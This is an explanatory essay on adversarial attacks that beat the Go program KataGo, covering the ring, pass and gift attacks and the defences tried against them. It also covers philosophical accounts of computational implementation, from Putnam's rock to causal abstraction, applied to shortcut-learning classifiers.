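KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the network, playing without search, was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits.

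Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

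| Defence | Original adversary | Newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | almost never wins | 91% at 512 visits (gift attack); 65% at 4,096 (ring attack) |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | almost never wins | 56% at 65,536 visits (ring attack) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | almost never wins | 42% at 65,536 visits; a different adversary 81% at 512 but 4% at 4,096 (both ring attacks) |
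| Vision transformer | wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits (ring attack) |

The visits in the table are the defending program's. More search still helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536.

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

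The new ring attacks differ from the old one in the size of the ring, the stones inside it or the surrounding position. People find these differences slight, and no variant is much harder for them to defend against. The networks learned to handle the variants they had trained on, but this training helped little against others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program safe. In the repeated contest, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

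AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo's new transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Stronger ordinary play is weak evidence that the ring problem has gone, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the original adversary beat it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, a 2025 paper on solving Go problems exactly, still lists such attacks among the known imperfections of programs like KataGo.

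People still need a head start to beat KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Pelrine, by contrast, had given a version of KataGo a nine-stone advantage and still won.

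### Why networks misjudge rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. In each layer of a convolutional network, a point on the board receives information only from nearby points. The network could count a large group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone would add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the result to the other.

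In a straight line of 20 stones with one liberty each, every stone has received the liberties of all the others after 19 rounds of passing, and adding its own gives the correct total of 20. If the same 20 stones form a ring, the liberties keep circulating and each stone's count keeps rising. After 30 rounds, a stone has received 30 from each side, so its count is 61. A network that counted like this would judge the ring very hard to capture.

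Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. The main evidence is that editing the position to break the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the inner group remains surrounded. Wu also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training does little to replace a simple method that works almost everywhere with a more complicated one.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels at layer 26 differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where in the network the difference between a ring and an open chain begins to matter, but it doesn't show that those channels count liberties.

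The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet this one misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. Tseng and colleagues therefore rule out convolution as the cause and consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, since a program that only plays itself may never explore positions it misjudges.

But self-play may not be necessary for the error either. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional and the other also had transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. So a network can learn the misjudgement from human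 games, and its architecture affects how bad the misjudgement is.

All these cases share a scarcity of rings, which supports the part of Wu's explanation about training data. Scarcity can't be the full explanation, because KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on many examples of others. Nobody has yet shown how the network judges a group's safety, so double counting remains a conjecture.

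### The pass attack and the scoring rules

Before finding the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won in another way. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. People then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches often use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which skip this step. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a few dead stones can stop a large territory from counting unless its owner captures them first. The version in these experiments removed dead stones automatically, but only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn.

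This adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won when the points were counted. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, one move before losing by about 86 points, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 135. A search of 32 visits was enough to defeat the attack.

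Wang and colleagues reject the defence that KataGo played correctly and the scoring was odd, even though a person might also pass in such a position and expect to win under human scoring. They had switched off KataGo's optional features for playing in a human style. Its network also receives the rules as an input, and its training had included the rules used in these games, although Wu put their share at no more than 20%.

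The instruction "play Go well" does not determine the intended move, because the same pass on the same board can win under one scoring system and lose under another. The intended move is clear once the rules are part of the input. Someone who wants a practice partner for people and someone who enters KataGo in a computer match want it to play different moves on some boards. The ring attack doesn't depend on the scoring system, since the adversary actually captures the stones.

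To stop the pass attack, the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it had legal moves outside territory that was already completely safe. The pass adversary then lost every game, but the repair caused mistakes in seki, standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones and passing is correct. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. This produced the ring attack, which also worked on the original program.

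### Three tasks that nearly coincide in self-play

Even with the rules fixed, KataGo's intended task could be any of three things. One is to predict the *best-play value* of a position, which is 1 if the player to move can force a win and 0 if the opponent can. Another is to predict the *self-play result*, the probability that the player to move wins when the same program plays both sides. The third is to make *sound choices*, which are moves that never turn a winning position into a losing one. A program that always made sound choices would win from every winning position against any opponent.

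A perfect program's self-play results would equal the best-play values, and choosing the move with the best value for itself would always be sound. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so it was reasonable to hope that a very strong self-play program would come close to having all three properties.

Positions with rings of stones distinguish the intended task from its correlate. Suppose Black has a ring that White can capture unless Black defends it now, and Black is otherwise far ahead. Suppose also that the program, playing White, finds the capture only one time in fifty.

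| | Black defends the ring | Black plays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best-play value for Black | 1 | 0 |
| Self-play result for Black | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sound choice | yes | no |

The value head learns from self-play results, so these games would barely train it to favour the defence. But an adversary that always finds the capture wins every game in which Black plays elsewhere. In the picture datasets, the labels were usually right and a correlate happened to agree with them. Here the program's own play produces the labels, so a blind spot shared by both sides can make them misleading about best play.

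KataGo's network may not have simply learned to predict self-play results. Before it trained on games started from ring positions, it was probably wrong on some rings about both the best-play value and the self-play result. This matters for whether its losses were errors at Go or success at something else. Two months after the developers began starting games from these positions, Wu reported a dramatic shift in the network's predictions for many of them. If the old predictions had matched the results of self-play from those positions, the new games would have given training little to correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the program's self-play results changed as it trained.

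A program can also choose sound moves without knowing their best-play values. If it never formed vulnerable rings, it could play soundly even if it badly misjudged every such ring. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that more search improves KataGo's results partly because KataGo then forms fewer rings. They compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, even if they are bad at recognising the poisonous ones.

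The three tasks also differ in how anyone could check them. Playing more games gives an estimate of the self-play result. Best-play values are much harder to obtain, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Exact solutions exist for small boards and for some local problems on the full board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) deals with the small boards. Analysis of a single game can prove a choice unsound by showing that the program threw away a winning position, but no number of wins can prove that all its choices are sound.

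No human player plays soundly against every opponent either. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* called its title misleading, because people had beaten KataGo with a strategy that took a lot of computation to find. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for winning. However, a human opponent can adapt between games, whereas the KataGo that the adversary trained against never changed.

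## Mapping accounts: does the network's behaviour mirror the task?

A classifier's test score and a Go program's wins record what each system did on the inputs it received, and more than one task can fit such a record. The simplest philosophical account of implementation requires only such a fit, so it cannot distinguish between those tasks. Under stricter accounts, what the system would have done on other inputs also matters. This is enough to determine what the shape-and-colour network computes, once someone has decided which other inputs count.

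### A rock that computes 0101

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives an exact version of the simple mapping account. A system P implements a computation M if and only if there is a grouping of P's microscopic states into types, and a function f from those types to the states of M, such that: whenever P is in a state of type p₁, with f(p₁) = m₁, and the rules of M lead from m₁ to m₂, P goes into a state of type p₂, with f(p₂) = m₂. "Whenever" covers only the occasions that actually arise.

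The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. An abstract device starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 at every step. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock's warming matches the device's sequence 0101, so on the simple mapping account the rock has computed that sequence.

### Putnam's seven minutes and Searle's wall

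Hilary Putnam proposed the account in the 1960s, and in 1988 he turned this kind of example into a general argument against it. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The argument concerns inputless finite-state automata, which have a finite number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows each one.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravitational influences from some natural clock always reach it. For the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. No two of these sets overlap. To make the rock implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B, we define a as "being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "being in s₂,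 s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and pairing a with A and b with B completes the mapping.

The construction works for any other inputless automaton. For one that cycles through A, B and C, we group s₁, s₄ and s₇ as A, s₂ and s₅ as B, and s₃ and s₆ as C. The rock therefore implements both automata during the same seven minutes.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that legitimate states often have the form "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇". A desktop computer's computational states, for example, correspond to different electrical signals in different components. Banning such groupings because they are not real physical states would rule out real computers along with rocks.

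In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) made a similar claim with less argument. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, so which program a system runs depends on an observer's interpretation.

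### Both tasks fit the same network

When a trained network runs on a chip, the states to pair are the values of its inputs, units and outputs. The intended task of the shape-and-colour network is a computation in which SQUARE leads to +1 and CIRCLE leads to −1. The training data contain only the inputs (1, 2) and (−1, −2). From the first training step onwards, the network always outputs +1 for the first input and −1 for the second. If we pair the first input with SQUARE and the second with CIRCLE, the network therefore implements the intended task on the simple mapping account. If we pair the same inputs with RED and GREEN, it implements the correlate as well.

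Even a green square need not change this. The network receives (1, −2) and outputs −1. We can keep the shape reading by pairing (1, −2) with CIRCLE and the red circle's input, (−1, 2), with SQUARE. The network then counts as reporting the shape on all four inputs. The simple mapping account allows this, even though the mapping groups pictures by colour and names the groups after shapes.

Putnam allowed less freedom than this, since he accepted, as Chalmers notes, that our purposes restrict how we may label inputs and outputs. But even if squares must map onto SQUARE, the account still counts only what actually happens. If the makers delete the network straight after training, it has implemented both tasks. If they show an exact copy one green square before deleting it, the copy has implemented only the correlate. The two networks have the same weights and work in the same way, so being shown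 one green square should not change which task a network implements.

### Is the surplus harmless?

Some philosophers accept that almost everything implements almost everything but deny that this matters. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, traces the worry to a separate premise, the computational sufficiency thesis, which holds that any system that implements the right computation has a mind. That premise would give a mind to a bucket of water that happens to implement the mind's program. Without it, the bucket can merely be described in one more way, and it shows no abilities that a computational theory would need to explain. Schweizer remarks that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering.

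This answers the worry that a bucket could count as thinking, but the puzzle about shape and colour does not depend on the sufficiency thesis. The network does have an ability that needs explaining, and the two tasks are rival descriptions of it. Schweizer advises starting from the abilities themselves. For the network, this means finding out how it sorts pictures, including green squares, which the simple mapping account does not cover until the network is shown one.

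Curtis-Trudel defends the surplus differently, by comparing it with counting. Gottlob Frege observed that one pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because a question about number comes with a concept that specifies what to count. Curtis-Trudel argues that computation similarly needs a labelling scheme, which groups physical states and gives each group a value. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, but OR if the labels are swapped. A system therefore implements a computation only relative to a scheme, and engineers and scientists usually have good reasons to choose one scheme over another.

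This rules out calling a green square a circle, because the makers' project determines that squares count as SQUARE. But the network's answers on red squares and green circles still fit the makers' scheme and a colour scheme equally well. Curtis-Trudel suggests preferring schemes that also predict well in new situations. For this network, these are green squares and red circles, so the choice again depends on inputs that training left out.

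### What would have happened with a green square

The counterfactual account builds those inputs into the definition. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla states the requirement for a computation with a set S of states, a set I of inputs and a transition function δ. A system implements the computation only if, for every state s in S and every input i in I, the system would go next into state δ(s, i) if it were to enter s and receive i. This condition applies even if the system never enters s or receives i.

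The extra requirement can also be put in causal or dispositional terms. On a causal account, each physical state must cause the next. On a dispositional account, each change must come from the system's own disposition, as a glass breaks because it is fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies all three accounts to the rock. The counterfactual is false because a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool rather than warm to T+1. The causal requirement fails because the sun, not the rock's earlier temperature, causes the rise. The dispositional requirement fails because the rock has no disposition of its own to go from T to T+1.

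The encyclopedia also reports Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam constructs his mapping after the fact. A genuine computational description fixes the pairing first and then predicts the system's later states. Putnam groups the rock's states only after observing them, so he cannot say which physical states will count as A in the eighth minute until that minute is over. His mapping resembles a classifier that has memorised its training pictures and cannot predict the labels of new ones.

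The counterfactual requirement determines whether the shape-and-colour network computes shape or colour. Let I contain all four pictures, with squares labelled as squares and red things as red. Given a green square, the network would score −3k and answer −1, which is wrong for shape and right for colour. Its answer to the red circle would also be wrong for shape and right for colour. So the network computes colour, not shape, and it did so even before anyone showed it a mismatched picture.

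The requirement also distinguishes the two networks that started from different weights but had identical losses throughout training. After 1,000 steps, the first would give a green square a score of about −5.1 and the second about +6.9. The first therefore computes colour and the second computes shape.

Much of the work on shortcuts tests such conditionals. For example, researchers gave a classifier an input that its training data did not contain, a picture of a Ferrari with a copyright tag pasted onto it, and the tag changed the classification from "car" to "horse". But Rescorla's condition concerns every input in I, and an experiment covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

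Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities can matter so much. Chalmers describes a question Tim Maudlin raised in 1989: could blocking a connection in an idle part of a system change what the system is consciously experiencing, just because it makes some counterfactuals about the system false? In 2002, Bishop argued for a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion. He claimed that, over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the states it goes through as it runs one program on one input. If conscious experience depends only on the trace, this result is as troubling as Putnam's. It also explains why we need counterfactuals to tell which task a network implements, since the training record is a collection of traces and the intended task and its correlate have the same ones.

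### Clocks, dials and tape recorders

Chalmers accepts the counterfactual requirement but shows that it rules out much less than it seems to. Suppose an automaton has two separate cycles, one between A and B and another between C and D. Any system that implements it would go to D if it were in C, even if it never enters C. Putnam's rock does not meet this condition. But a system can meet it if it has a clock, which reliably goes through a series of readings, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we pair the clock's successive readings with A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we pair them with C, D, C, D. All the conditionals are then true, because the clock would have kept running if the dial had been at 2. This way, any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton. Sprevak notes that a wristwatch inside the system would be enough.

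Automata that respond to inputs are harder to implement trivially, but Chalmers gives a construction for them too. Suppose a system records all its inputs, as a tape recorder would, so that each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can then work out which state the automaton would reach after each sequence and map the system's state to it. A system with such a record and a dial therefore implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

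Suppose one machine always answers 0, and another tests whether each number is prime but answers 0 either way. With a recorder and a dial added, the first machine implements the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

The counterfactual requirement is thus much better at settling which function a system computes than which procedure it uses. The shape-and-colour network is an example even without a recorder, because its four scores already differ. One roundabout procedure checks whether shape and colour match, then reports the shape if they do and the opposite of the shape if they don't. On all four pictures, this gives the same answers as reporting the colour. We can pair the scores with the procedure's intermediate states as follows.

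| Picture | Score | Intermediate state in the roundabout procedure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 5k | match, square | +1 |
| Green circle | −5k | match, circle | −1 |
| Green square | −3k | mismatch, square | −1 |
| Red circle | 3k | mismatch, circle | +1 |

Every conditional is true under this pairing. So if the counterfactual account treats each intermediate state as a single undivided item, it implies that the network checks for a match and then reports the shape or its opposite. But the network only multiplies two numbers by their weights and adds the results.

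### Requiring separate parts

Chalmers remedies this by considering automata with several components. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], and each entry has a rule that determines its next value from the current list and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate part for each entry, and the right transitions must hold for every combination of values. Chalmers proposes that each part occupy a separate region of space. Few systems have parts that interact in the right way, so a rock no longer counts as implementing every automaton.

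On this account, the network does not follow the roundabout procedure. Its natural parts are the two products it adds, ks for shape and 4kc for colour. Neither indicates whether shape and colour match, so no part corresponds to that entry.

Chalmers's account now depends on what counts as a part, and Sprevak argues that Chalmers has not said. A list of numbers can be rewritten as one number by using the entries as exponents of successive primes, so [1, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18. If an automaton's states are lists, encoding each state this way produces an automaton with the same transitions but no components. The two automata differ only in notation unless the parts must be independent in some physical sense.

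Separate regions of space do not supply that sense. They are not necessary, because radio signals of different frequencies can carry different values through the same place, and a computer can move a value to a new location in memory during a calculation. They are also not sufficient, because each region of a rock is itself an open system, so Putnam's construction applies to each one. With the borders between regions serving as inputs and outputs, the regions together implement the automaton with several components.

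Sprevak also doubts that lists of states can express every kind of computation. A Turing machine separates its control, the internal state of its read-write head, from the data on its tape. Chalmers's translation puts the head's state and the tape's squares in one long list, which removes the distinction between control and data.

The point about space applies to neural networks. Software often reuses the same memory for successive layers, so separate values can occupy the same place at different times. A network can also represent two features as different patterns of activity over the same units. Sprevak still thinks that some requirement of independent parts is correct, and prefers to define the parts by what they represent. Machine learning researchers have instead tried to find a network's parts by changing its internal values and observing the effects. Their version, causal abstraction,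 has its own triviality problem.

### Three conditions for a robust mapping

The most recent of these accounts keeps the idea of a mapping but limits how much information the paired states may carry. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise the proposal of their 2024 book, which they call the robust mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its three conditions:

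1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto that value.
2. If the physical states p₁ and p₂ map onto the computational states s₁ and s₂, the physical transition from p₁ to p₂ must map onto the computational transition from s₁ to s₂.
3. Every physical state that maps onto a computational state s must carry as much information about the course of the computation as s does, neither more nor less.

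The rock fails the third condition. A reading of 0 could come from the first or third step of the sequence 0101, but the rock's temperature reveals which. The same condition excludes clocks and dials. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that Anderson and Piccinini treat constructions of Chalmers's kind as merely "weak" descriptions, which satisfy only the first two conditions. A "robust" description satisfies all three. A "strong" one also requires that an agent be able to use the system for the computation, as people use ordinary computers.

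For the shape-and-colour network, the first condition excludes the roundabout procedure, since no part of the network has states for "match" and "mismatch". The second excludes the intended task once the inputs include green squares, because the task requires +1 for any square and the network gives −1 for green ones. The plain colour task, in which red leads to +1 and green to −1, meets all three conditions. Red squares and red circles both map onto RED, and either picture gives exactly the same information about the answer as RED does.

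The third condition can separate two networks that give the same answers. Suppose the procedure is "take in the shape and the colour, keep only the colour, and answer by it". In the trained network, the scores 5k and 3k would both have to stand for "red" at the middle step. But we can also tell from a score of 5k that the picture was a square, which we can't tell from "red". If the course of the computation includes the inputs that led up to a state, the network fails the condition and does not implement this procedure. The network with weights (0, 2.5) passes because its score, 5c, encodes only the colour.

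The robust mapping account does not help distinguish shape from colour any better than the simpler accounts do on the training pictures alone. If the only inputs are red squares and green circles, the shape task also meets all three conditions.

### A network that computes neither candidate

Once the labels and inputs are fixed, the counterfactual and robust accounts give a definite answer, but often one that nobody had in mind. A network's weights determine its output for every possible input, so strictly speaking it computes exactly one function on those inputs, which may be neither the intended task nor the correlate.

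The four pictures don't show this because they are all in bright colours. Let c range from −1 for bright green, through 0 for grey, to +1 for bright red. The score is still k(s + 4c), so colour determines the answer only if c is above 0.25 or below −0.25. Between those values, shape determines it.

| Picture | s | c | Score | Network's answer | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red circle | −1 | 1 | 3k | +1 | colour |
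| Pale red circle | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2k | −1 | shape |
| Pale green square | +1 | −0.2 | 0.2k | +1 | shape |
| Bright green square | +1 | −1 | −3k | −1 | colour |

The first network computes the sign of s + 4c. "Report the colour" describes this function on bright pictures but fails on pale mismatched ones. The second network, with a score of about 7.7s + 0.8c, answers by shape at every value of c, so it computes the intended task exactly, although both networks had the same training record.

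Networks of practical size are usually more like the first one. When shape and texture conflicted, ResNet-50 usually classified by texture but sometimes by shape, so it doesn't consistently follow either. The ordinary Waterbirds network got too many mismatched pictures right to be classifying by background alone, and too few to be consistently identifying the bird.

Rescorla accepts that a system does not literally implement an inaccurate description, even if the description is useful. For example, a computer scientist may find it useful to treat a desktop computer as having unlimited memory. By this strict standard, hardly any trained image classifier implements a task that we could state in a sentence.

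A looser account requires the network and the task to agree only on most inputs, but what counts as "most" depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Among bright pictures, the first network agrees with the shape task on 100% of the training distribution, on 50% if all four kinds are equally common, and on none of the mismatched ones. If one picture in a hundred is mismatched, the network reports the shape correctly 99% of the time. Calling a network *approximately* a shape detector therefore requires choosing a set of inputs and how often each occurs.

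### Which inputs belong to the task

Even the strict version requires choosing a set of inputs, I. With the labels held fixed, the first network computes both tasks if I contains only the training pictures, colour alone if I contains the four bright pictures, and neither task if I includes the pale ones. The conditionals about the network are the same in all three cases, but they have to match the task on different inputs.

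Every computational description leaves some inputs out. Rescorla's example is an elevator controller with four buttons: open, close, up and down. Its table specifies what to do when someone presses one button, but not when someone presses two at once. An elevator that did something odd in that case would still implement the table. A defender of the colour-reading network could argue that the intended task likewise leaves out green squares, and that the network carries out the task on every input the task covers.

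Allowing every possible input doesn't work either, because most possible pictures are meaningless noise, for which "what shape is it?" has no correct answer. A task can only cover inputs for which it specifies an output. This limit doesn't exclude green squares, which are plainly squares.

Within that limit, the choice depends on what people want the system for. Rescorla takes a similar view of other gaps in computational descriptions, holding that users can stipulate what they mean where current practice leaves a description open. If a factory paints every square red and every circle green, its engineers can stipulate that the task covers only those objects. The shape task and the colour task are the same function on that domain, so the engineers don't need to choose between them. If they want a general shape detector, the task also covers green squares, even if none appear in the training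 set.

Copeland's complaint about Putnam suggests a limit on such stipulations. The domain, like the mapping, has to be settled before anyone looks at the network's answers. Putnam could make the rock fit any automaton because he grouped its states after seeing what it did. A maker could likewise make any network fit the intended task by waiting for its mistakes and then declaring those inputs outside the task. For example, it would be cheating to see the COVID-19 networks do badly on Spanish X-rays and then say the task had only ever concerned the original sources.

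On a mapping account, whether a shortcut classifier implements the task depends partly on people and partly on the network. People decide which pictures count and how to label them. Given those choices, the weights determine that the network would classify a green square as a circle, and no further interpretation can change that. If the task covers pictures in which the correlation breaks, a classifier that relies on the correlate does not implement the task, and often it does not purely implement the correlate either.

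### Which positions count in Go

The rules of Go determine the labels and, at least in principle, the right answers. They leave open the choice of inputs, because most legal positions never arise in play. Even at 300 moves a game, the roughly 57 million games that KataGo had learned from by 2022 contain fewer than 20 billion of the roughly 10^170 legal positions. Games had therefore tested KataGo's behaviour in only a tiny fraction of legal positions.

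A program that plays Go needs a smaller domain than one that analyses positions. The playing program only has to handle positions that can arise from its own moves and any replies by its opponent, so its domain excludes formations it would never build. The analysis program has to handle every legal position, including those no strong program would reach, because users can enter any of them.

Positions with vulnerable rings belong to both domains, because the adversary reached them from an empty board by legal moves against KataGo's own replies. Excluding them would mean restricting who the opponent is or how they play, and under the rules of Go, an opponent need not play like KataGo. Restricting opponents to humans would not exclude these positions either, since a human player, Kellin Pelrine, also won with them.

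If the task is to make sound choices, KataGo therefore did not implement it when it searched with 4,096 visits. On the counterfactual account, this was true even before anyone discovered the attack, because the frozen program would have lost its rings to such an opponent from the day its training ended. On the simple mapping account, its games before the discovery could not have counted against it in this respect, because no opponent had yet played that way.

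KataGo does not implement sound play exactly on a narrower domain either. With the rules and bonus points fixed, an empty board has a single value under best play. If Black wins one self-play game from an empty board and White wins another, at least one of those games contains an unsound choice. At most, KataGo's choices are approximately sound, and how good the approximation is depends again on how often different positions occur. Large rings rarely matter in ordinary games, so the fault barely shows there. Against the adversary, the same program lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits because of this fault.

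## Causal abstraction: intervening inside the network

Mapping accounts do little to determine which procedure a network follows. Researchers can study the procedure directly by overwriting any internal value of a trained network and observing the effect on the output. Causal abstraction defines implementation through such experiments. A network implements an algorithm if, under a fixed translation between the two, changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

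### Matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues, who defend this account, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the remaining values in order. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, so its value no longer depends on earlier variables, and later variables that depend on it are computed from the new value.

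The main example comes from a test that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so C is 1. Holding B₂ at 0 while keeping the inputs the same changes C to 0.

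Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as this algorithm. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

In other words, we get the same state whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

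*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation need not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. *Constructive abstraction* adds this information by assigning each variable of H its own group of L's variables and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. The groups can't overlap, and some of L's variables may not belong to any group. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the τ and ω built from these maps make H an exact transformation of L.

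### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements the algorithm in this sense. Its units use the function ReLU(n), which is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer has four units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The first two add up to p, the difference between x₁ and x₂ without its sign, and the last two add up to q, the same for x₃ and x₄. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these four the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its value is

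y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The network's answer is "alike" if y is 0 and "not alike" if y is positive.

| Pairs | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| Only the second matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Only the first matches | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Neither matches | 1 | 1 | 0 | alike |

The minus signs are necessary because with weights of +0.99, the output for two mismatched pairs would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as "not alike".

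We can align the algorithm with the network by matching B₁ to the first two units of the first layer, with the value 1 when the two units are equal. B₂ matches the other two units in the same way, and nothing in the algorithm matches the second layer. An *interchange intervention* can test this alignment by replacing part of the network's internal state on one input, the base, with the state of that part on another input, the source. For example, suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two units are 1 and 0 on the source, and copying these values into the run on the base makes p equal to 1 and changes the answer from "alike" to "not alike". The algorithm's answer changes in the same way when B₁ is set to 0, its value on the source.

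The alignment covers only states that some input can produce. No input makes the first two units both 1. If an experimenter forced them to that value while the second pair matched, the units would be equal, so B₁ would be 1 and the algorithm would predict "alike". But p would be 2 and y would be 0.02, so the network would answer "not alike". Like the counterfactual account, causal abstraction also has to specify the inputs to which it applies. The network's units accept any number, and for (1, 0, 0.001, 0), where neither pair matches, the network outputs about 0.008 and gets the answer wrong.

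### Giving the state new coordinates

In trained networks, variables like B₁ and B₂ seldom match specific groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on this task found no such groups, but found both variables after rotating the coordinates of the layer's state.

A worked example in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), shows why rotation can help. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, pass into two units that store them in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The first unit's value is about 0.94 for the input (1, 0), 0.34 for (0, 1) and 1.28 for (1, 1). Neither unit alone corresponds to an input, but rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives two variables that each match one input.

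Such a change of coordinates is a *translation*, a one-to-one function from the states of the model to the states of a redescribed model. Geiger and colleagues use translations to define implementation. A system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of allowed translations, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system as redescribed by some translation in that class. They call this *abstraction under translation*.

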